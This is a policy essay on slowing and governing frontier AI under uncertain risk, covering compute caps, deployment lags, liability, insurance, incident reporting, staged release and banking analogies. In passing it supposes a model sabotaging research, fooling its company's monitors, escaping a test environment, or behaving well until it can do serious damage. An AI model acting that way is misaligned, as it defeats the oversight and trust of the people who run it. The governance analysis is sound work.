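Suppose that Claude Mythos had finished training on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic began using it internally, and that a three-month lag had applied. Judging by how long such studies have taken, evaluators who started that day could have finished the following work by the end of the lag.

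| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| METR's existing tasks finished | 10 March |
| Three-week exercise against the company's monitoring finished | 17 March |
| An 11-week study finished | 12 May |
| *Staff may start using the model for AI research* | 24 May |
| Eight-month laboratory trial finished | 24 October |

Without the lag, evaluators would have finished none of this before staff started using the model. The lag would have given them time to finish everything except the laboratory trial, which would need a lag of at least eight months.

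METR's own 11-week study would not have worked, though, because nobody can measure how a new model affects the speed of research while researchers are forbidden to use it. The lag helps more with studies of the model itself, such as tests of whether it tries to get around restrictions or can fool the monitors.

New models would also arrive during the wait. At Anthropic's average of one launch every 31 days, about three would be waiting at any time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes reducing this number by covering only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The wait for each version would start when the company files a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find.

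A fixed lag ends on schedule even if evaluators find a serious problem. If the 11-week study had found on 12 May that Mythos sabotaged research, the rule would still have let staff use it 12 days later. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal use to reallocating computing power, but according to Lifland and Dean, he mostly discusses such a block within a regime based on risk assessment. Under that regime, evaluators' findings could keep the block in place.

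This would make much better use of the time, but it would require someone to judge the model's risk, which a fixed lag avoids. If the study were inconclusive, someone would have to decide whether to extend the wait. A reasonable compromise is a fixed minimum wait that nobody can shorten but an agency can extend if it finds a specific problem. Evaluators would then get their three months even if they could not agree on the model's risk.

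### The line between capability and safety research

A tool that catches an agent's mistakes makes the agent safer, but customers will also pay more for an agent that makes fewer mistakes, and the next model may learn from the corrections. Dean and Larsen would count building this tool as capability research because of these side effects. They admit that many cases are hard to classify, but argue that the exact line doesn't matter as long as companies can't make large capability gains with work that isn't counted as capability research.

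A strict definition makes useful safety work compete with ordinary capability research for the same 15%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues have another solution for their minimum share of safety research. A company could count any work towards the minimum if it published the code and results, with limited exceptions. Few companies would do their most valuable capability research under that condition, because competitors could copy it. The auditor would check only whether the company had published the work. But some safety research, such as new ways to defeat a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish, so the exceptions would need supervision.

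Lags raise a smaller version of the same problem, because someone has to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. If a new model is allowed to answer staff emails but not to improve training code, auditors have to tell the two uses apart.

### Progress with less computing power

Researchers also find ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a cap that constrains developers today may not constrain them in two years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing power each took to develop. The results suggest that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation much. But among the improvements that took significant resources, the computing power needed has doubled each year, so a cap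 might slow future innovation more than it would have slowed past innovation.

Recent progress at Anthropic may also depend more on computing power than METR thought. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the speed-up from METR's 80% to less than half. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt:

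software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this equation, cutting research's share of computing power from 66% to 20% would slow software progress by a factor of 1.7 if labour stayed the same. But the cap also limits AI labour, which runs on the company's chips. If all labour fell as much as computing power, progress would slow by a factor of 3.3. The true figure should be in between, because a cap on computing doesn't reduce the number of human researchers. Disclosures would show outsiders how much computing power research gets, which would help settle the disagreement.

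Governments could also tighten a cap as efficiency improves. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues propose that governments measure capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly using private tests, and adjust the required shares accordingly. This approach is much less demanding than measuring risk, although the index could become less reliable if benchmarks saturate.

Extra safety research may not have to come at the expense of capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company can also take computing power for safety research from its customers. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, doing this early reduces it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts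 capability research.

These percentages follow from assumptions about how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured. Taking computing power from customers also doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, so it would not help with a laboratory trial that is waiting for cells to grow.

### Rivals abroad

If only American companies slow down, Chinese ones might overtake them. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates could make its research about 1.9 times as fast.

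The limit in Dean and Larsen's example would use up almost all of that advantage. If the Chinese company kept using 66% of its computing power for capability research and the American one used 20%, the two would have nearly the same amount for research. With a 15% cap, the American company would have about a fifth less than the Chinese one. Parrack mentions using twice as much for research as China does, which would allow a share of about 38%. America should keep its lead under a cap at that level, but the cap would also slow progress much less.

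Slower progress at the American frontier would probably slow China as well. Chinese companies learn from American models' outputs, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that these companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. American companies could use the time to improve their security. They might also avoid some setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

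These replies are good enough to justify a short slowdown. They are much weaker as a case for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are needed to make the risk very small, which is why he also wants an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he appears to expect more from a domestic slowdown than Lifland does. An agreement would need ways to check foreign data centres. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that CAISI and industry work together to develop verification technology and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without the other country's help.

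### When to loosen the limit

Someone eventually has to decide when to relax a limit, and the obvious reason to do so is that the risk has become acceptable. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues include this stage in their plan. Under their ideal policy, outside assessors would enforce a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. A company that stayed at that limit would run an 11% risk over a year. Assessors can't currently distinguish 1% from 0.1% or 10%, and the group acknowledges that the policy would take more preparation and be hard to carry out well.

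A cap or lag still leaves the problem of measuring risk, but companies would proceed slowly while nobody can tell how dangerous their models are, rather than at full speed as under disclosure alone. Developers would have a reason to pay for better risk assessment, since good evidence could get the limit relaxed. They would also have a reason to lobby for a lower standard of evidence.

Lawmakers could tie each relaxation of the limits to specific work, such as a finished laboratory trial or a successful test of a company's security, to avoid having to reach a general verdict. They could also set a schedule in advance, which would be predictable but wouldn't adjust to what evaluators found in the meantime.

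According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training leads to rapid progress later only if it either ends suddenly or is evaded by companies, and if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. Raising the cap gradually would reduce the risk from a sudden end. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for adjustable restrictions on research computing instead of a pause. A pause may use up time before the most critical capabilities arrive, whereas adjustable limits can be strictest when those capabilities are close, provided officials recognise that point as it approaches.

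### The politics of slowing down

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects American politicians to try to slow AI down soon, whether or not anyone has worked out a good way to do it. More incidents or faster progress could frighten them into acting. Leicht thinks competition with China will no longer stop them, because America's lead is large and the situation is volatile. Without a better plan, they might shut down one or two companies, ban new models, or order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

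The last of these is also the first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which presents it as a temporary pause until better rules are ready. The same order could therefore be a planned stopgap or an improvised crackdown, depending on whether companies and officials had prepared the next step.

Leicht argues that people who want AI to advance quickly also have a reason to support pacing. Their worst outcome is a government takeover of the industry, which is most likely if progress gets so far ahead of institutions that politicians panic. A moderate limit might prevent that, and it would give defenders and institutions time to adapt without requiring agreement on what makes a model safe. Companies that sell a lot of AI services may object less to input limits than to other rules. Leicht notes Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might move computing power from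 research to serving customers.

But Leicht also considers input limits fairly easy to game. He recommends preparing two other kinds of pacing: safety gates, standards that companies must meet before developing further, and speed limits, which restrict how much progress is allowed at a time. He would combine all three in sequence. Input limits are the natural place to start while risk assessment is weak, because safety gates depend on it and even speed limits need a measure of capability.

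Companies could prepare for any of these by logging and publishing how they use their computing power before a law requires it. In a comment on the open letter, John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government gets involved. Voluntary disclosures would let each company see whether its rivals were slowing down, and auditors would find weaknesses in the method while mistakes were still easy to correct.

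## Rules that correct errors and limit damage

Caps and lags delay a model's use, but someone may still misjudge the model when the delay ends. Lawmakers can plan for such mistakes with rules that make them easier to notice or limit the harm they do. Several of these rules come from industries where regulators could not measure the danger directly, so there is some record of how well they work.

### Requiring companies to manage their own risks

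Regulators usually prescribe a method, such as a filter on a chimney, or set a result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and check whether companies achieve it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes an alternative for when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one method to suit them all. Under management-based regulation, each company has to analyse its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep records.

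American food safety rules are a good example. Inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which doesn't reveal bacteria, and laboratory results can arrive after a company has had to ship perishable food. Since the 1990s, meat and fish processors have had to do the following:

1. Identify what could go wrong at each stage of production.
2. Find the points where they can control those hazards, and set a limit for each point.
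3. Monitor the limits, and decide in advance what to do if something exceeds one.
4. Keep records that inspectors can read.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) proposes much the same for AI companies. A company would document what its system is for and how it could fail, then monitor it for problems after release. The requirements would be stricter for systems that could do more harm or had caused trouble before, and might include official approval of the company's plan. Some AI laws already work this way. The EU's AI Act requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework.

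There is some evidence that such rules reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found that toxic air pollution was lower in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illnesses fell after planning rules took effect. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on this approach.

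Enforcement is a large part of the problem. Three years after the food rules reached fish processors, most still had plans that did not comply. Inspectors visited once a year and examined one product line, which wasn't running about half the time. Meat plants had inspectors on site continuously, but Coglianese and Lazer report that they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. The two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. Illinois's AI audits have a similar weakness, since they check whether a developer follows its own framework.

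The approach also relies on companies knowing more about their risks than the government does. AI developers do, but they may still not know whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds showed. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, objects that risk management can't prevent harm from outcomes nobody can forecast. Coglianese and Crum would reply that a duty to plan at least makes companies look for dangers they would otherwise leave undefined.

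However, companies' findings may not reach the plan. The hazards that only a company's own experts can recognise are also the easiest to leave out. Companies may also filter out warnings unintentionally because they fit new duties into existing routines, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Management-based rules therefore seem most useful for precautions that people already understand, such as limiting who can copy a model or rehearsing how to shut down a misbehaving agent. An auditor can check these without estimating how dangerous the model is. It is much harder to find out whether a plan reduces the chance of a rare catastrophe. Researchers could count illnesses after the food rules took effect, but a decade without an AI catastrophe would be little evidence that the plans worked.

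### Making developers pay for harm

A company that is liable for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator knows how to. Liability works best for fairly common harms that a company can afford to pay for. Courts then have cases to learn from, and companies can see which precautions would have saved them money.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that liability applies only after someone has suffered harm, and that it may be hard to show what caused the harm and who should pay. Showing this is even harder with general-purpose models. If one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a customer misuses the product, each can blame the others.

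A developer can lose only what it is worth, which weakens its incentive to prevent larger losses. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million. Society would benefit from a safeguard that removes the risk for $2 billion a year, but the developer would expect to lose money by paying for it.

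Lawmakers could require developers to buy insurance, which would make more money available for claims and make developers pay for risk, through premiums, before anything goes wrong. Insurers also have a reason to inspect their customers, because they may have to pay for an accident if they overlook a fault, whereas an auditor may be tempted to overlook one to keep a client. The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried using insurers' safety engineers to check whether chemical companies comply with its risk management rules.

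However, an insurer has to estimate the risk to set a price. For $50 billion of cover, the expected yearly payout is $5 million if the yearly chance of a full claim is one in 10,000, and $500 million if it is one in 100. Evaluators can't yet tell insurers which figure is closer for a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurers might charge for the worse case or refuse to sell the cover, and if they all refuse, compulsory insurance becomes a ban. If lawmakers lower the required cover until someone will sell it, the largest losses remain uninsured.

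Compulsory insurance is still worth considering for harms that insurers can price. If several insurers inspected the same developer and quoted very different premiums, lawmakers would also have direct evidence of how uncertain the risk was.

### Learning from incidents

Investigators can find the cause of a failure without being able to measure risk in general. After a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that its system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was or whether she would cross the car's path. The person who should have taken over was allegedly watching TV on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plans might have called for more testing at night.

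They favour moving towards a mandatory, central system for reporting AI incidents, which would help companies and regulators see whether a new problem resembles a known one. AIAAIC, a private organisation, already keeps a public collection of incidents, but companies don't have to contribute. METR has investigated the hack of Hugging Face, but as a nonprofit it has no power to demand evidence. An official investigator would need a legal right to see a company's logs and interview its staff.

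The law also has to define an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers events that lead to harms such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so an agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage might not qualify.

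Leaving out near misses would waste most of the evidence. Suppose a company's agents have one near miss a month, and one in a hundred turns into serious harm. Investigators who hear only about serious harm would wait more than eight years, on average, for their first case. Those who also hear about near misses would have 12 cases in the first year and could fix some of the causes before anyone was hurt.

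Companies will be reluctant to report near misses if doing so brings fines or lawsuits. American environmental regulators had a similar problem with companies' internal audits, so they assured companies that they would generally not use the audits against them. For AI, lawmakers could protect prompt and honest reports and punish concealment. The Federal Aviation Administration lets people anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots, and a similar channel for AI companies' employees would make incidents harder to hide.

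Incidents give less warning of dangers that don't start small. A model that behaved well until it could do serious damage would leave few near misses to report. Findings about a particular model may also be out of date by the time an investigation ends, though findings about a company's monitoring or security should last longer.

### Releasing models in steps

A developer that isn't sure a model is safe can give it to a few trusted users first, much as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. If those users find a problem, the developer can fix it while few people are exposed. Software companies with early access may also repair flaws in their own products before criminals can use the model to find them.

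An early release reveals common problems but often misses rare ones. If a flaw causes harm once in ten million conversations, a trial of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. At a billion conversations a day, the same flaw would cause harm about 100 times a day. Trusted users also differ from the people who worry assessors most, so a trial among vetted laboratories may show that a model is reliable without revealing much about what a criminal could get it to do.

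The developer therefore has to be able to withdraw the model later. The harm before it succeeds is roughly

harm = users × harm per user per day × (days to notice + days to withdraw)

If a company takes 60 days to notice a problem and one day to withdraw the model, withdrawing it instantly would prevent little of the harm. Noticing the problem in 30 days would prevent almost half of it. Good incident reporting can therefore make the power to withdraw a model much more valuable.

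Withdrawing a model is technically easy while it runs only on computers that the developer controls. Anthropic, for example, temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded or stolen, and withdrawing a model doesn't make people forget dangerous instructions it has already given them. Publishing a model's weights should therefore require stronger evidence of safety than offering the model as a service.

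Withdrawing a model also gets harder as customers depend on it more. A hospital may have built its records system around the model, and a sudden withdrawal could itself endanger people. Companies could keep an older model ready as a substitute, and lawmakers could decide in advance which events require a suspension. Without such rules, the developer will have to decide during a crisis, with a strong financial reason to wait for more evidence.

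### Approvals that expire

A mistaken approval can do less damage if it lasts only a few months. American rules on dangerous chemicals, adopted after the 1984 Bhopal disaster killed more than 2,000 people, contain a mild version of this idea. Companies must certify their operating procedures every year, arrange an audit every three years, and update the procedures when the process or the available knowledge changes.

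Approvals for AI models would need to expire much sooner. At METR's current doubling time, the best models' time horizon grows about a thousandfold in three years. An approved model doesn't necessarily change in that time, but users learn to get more out of it and attackers learn to defeat its safeguards. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a margin for about a year of such gains. A regulator could also set an expiry date, so that approval would end even if nobody had noticed that the margin had run out.

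A second review corrects a mistake only if it is better than the first. If reviewers rerun the same saturated test, they will probably repeat the mistake. Each renewal should therefore use new evidence, such as incident reports or the results of a laboratory trial that was still under way when the model was first approved.

Frequent renewals would take a lot of work. Suppose a company launches a model every month and retires each one after eight months. With six-month approvals, each model would need a first review and one renewal, which makes 24 reviews a year. If each review took two and a half people 11 weeks, as METR's study at Anthropic did, about five would be under way at any time, and this one company would need about 13 people working full-time on its reviews. Without enough people, reviews would back up, as they did for the meat inspectors. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies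 may then be stuck with old plans, or may use new ones for years before anyone reviews them.

The law has to specify what happens if an approval expires before reviewers decide whether to renew it. If the approval lapses, a company has to withdraw even a harmless model because of a government backlog, and officials will be under pressure to renew without looking closely. If the approval continues, the expiry date has little effect. Regulators could reduce the backlog by fully reviewing only the strongest models and any weaker ones with new incidents, and renewing the rest after a short check.

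### Preparing society for what models can do

Dangerous capabilities may spread even if every regulated developer is careful, because someone may steal a model or a foreign company may publish one. Resilience measures reduce the harm that follows, for example by repairing widely used software, detecting disease outbreaks early and stockpiling protective equipment.

Unlike most of the other designs, resilience doesn't depend on knowing which model is dangerous. For deliberate attacks, the expected harm is roughly

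harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Better preparation that halves the damage from each successful attack halves the total damage, whether a model has raised the chance of success by 10% or tenfold. It also limits the damage from attacks that don't use AI, so the money spent on it isn't wasted if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people feared.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses Hurricane Katrina to show how heavily harm depends on preparation. Nearly 1,400 people died, and the government later built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But the harm also resulted from depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which a better levee would not repair. Similarly, an assessor who looks only at an AI model will miss much of what determines how many people it could hurt. People outside AI companies, such as those who run hospitals or power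 grids, often have the expertise needed to reduce that harm.

Defenders still have to decide which weaknesses matter, and new equipment or buildings can take years. A software company can release a fix in days, but many customers will install it late. Defenders may also prepare for the last disaster while attackers look for a different method. Resilience helps least if people lose control of a highly capable AI system, because the system could look for weaknesses nobody had prepared for. A delay from a cap or lag would especially help slow defensive projects.

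### What banking regulators did when risk models failed

Banking regulators have already added a crude limit to their rules because more sophisticated measures of risk had failed. A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. An international agreement reached in Basel in 1988 set a minimum for

risk-weighted ratio = capital / sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

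The five weights ran from zero for the safest assets to 100% for risky ones, and a person could do the calculation on paper. In 2004 the second Basel agreement let banks use their own models to calculate credit risk. In a Bank of England speech, *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) estimate that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters, typically based on a few decades of data or less.

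Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $3 billion in capital, and its models produce an average risk weight of 20%. Its risk-weighted ratio is a comfortable 15%, but a 3% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. Many banks borrowed too much before the 2008 crisis while their risk-based ratios looked strong, according to BIS's *Basel III leverage ratio framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements. Regulators responded by adding a minimum for

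leverage ratio = capital / total exposure

In this simple case, the bank's exposure equals its assets, so its leverage ratio is 3%. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how risky each asset is. BIS's *Leverage ratio*, which sets out the current rules, describes the ratio as a simple "backstop" to the risk-based requirements.

Haldane and Madouros tested both ratios on about 100 of the world's largest banks, of which 37 failed or needed government help in the crisis. Before the crisis, these 37 banks' risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different from the other banks', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average. In a simulation of share prices, they also found that the correct model would need about 400 years of daily data to beat a much simpler one.

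Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio was a better predictor than the simple ratio. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. These banks already had to meet a leverage limit, so some may have turned to riskier assets. Alternatively, complex measures may work better where risk is easier to estimate. If the second explanation is right, the result for large banks is more relevant to frontier AI, and it supports simple limits such as compute caps.

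Critics of the leverage ratio complain that it treats safe and risky assets alike. The law firm Davis Polk, quoted in the finance magazine CFO, objects that two banks with "vastly different risk profiles" could have to hold the same capital. A compute cap would likewise slow a careful developer as much as a reckless one. Both rules also leave room for evasion, since a bank can buy riskier assets without increasing its total assets, and a developer can use its limited computing power for the most dangerous research.

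For these reasons, the Basel rules use both ratios. Haldane and Madouros would give the leverage ratio a larger role, at least for the biggest banks. AI regulators could likewise combine tests of each model with a cap or lag that good test results could not remove. In 2009 Britain's Financial Services Authority asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same imaginary portfolio. AI regulators could similarly have several evaluators assess the same model separately. The more their answers differed, the less weight any one assessment would deserve.

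Compute caps differ from bank capital requirements in three ways. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, but a compute cap affects only when a model arrives, so it absorbs none. A dollar of assets stays roughly comparable from year to year, whereas a chip-hour of research produces more capability as methods improve, so regulators would have to keep tightening the cap. Finally, a government can put new money into a failed bank, but it cannot retrieve a stolen model.

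Banking regulators also had failures to learn from. Haldane and Madouros calculate that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in the crisis, and that about 4% would have struck the best balance between missed failures and false alarms. The Basel minimum is 3%, and regulators relaxed some stricter parts of their 2013 proposal after substantial opposition, according to Mondaq's *Basel III framework the leverage ratio*. Lawmakers choosing between a 5% and a 15% compute cap have no comparable record of catastrophes. A company can follow a simple limit without measuring risk, but whoever sets the limit still has to judge the risk.

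### What each design still has to measure

Most of these designs need something easier to measure than a model's overall danger. They differ more in whether they help against irreversible harm, which nobody can undo or compensate for, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of control over AI. A rule that acts only after such harm can do little except deter it beforehand.

| Design | What someone still has to measure | How soon it acts | Does it help against irreversible harm? |
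|---|---|---|---|
| Management-based rules | Whether the plan is sound and the company follows it | Before and during use | Partly, for dangers the company foresees and admits |
| Liability | What caused the harm, who is responsible and what it cost | After harm, though the threat of payment can deter earlier | Little, because the loss can exceed what a company owns |
| Compulsory insurance | The chance and size of a claim | Before release, through premiums and inspections | Little, beyond precautions the insurer demands |
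| Incident reporting and investigation | Whether something went wrong, and why | After a failure or near miss | Only if a smaller failure gives warning |
| Gradual release and withdrawal | Early signs of harm | From the first outside use | Partly, if signs appear in time and nobody has copied the model |
| Expiring approvals | The model's risk, at every renewal | At each expiry date | Partly, if a better review comes before the harm |
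| Resilience | Which weaknesses matter and whether defences work | Days for some software repairs, years for large projects | Yes, for dangers that defenders have prepared for |
| Compute cap | Computing power spent on capability research, and how strict to make the limit | Immediately | It delays the danger and gives people time to prepare |
| Deployment lag | When training finished, which models are more capable, and which uses are covered | Before the covered use begins | Partly, if evaluators find the danger and someone can extend the wait |
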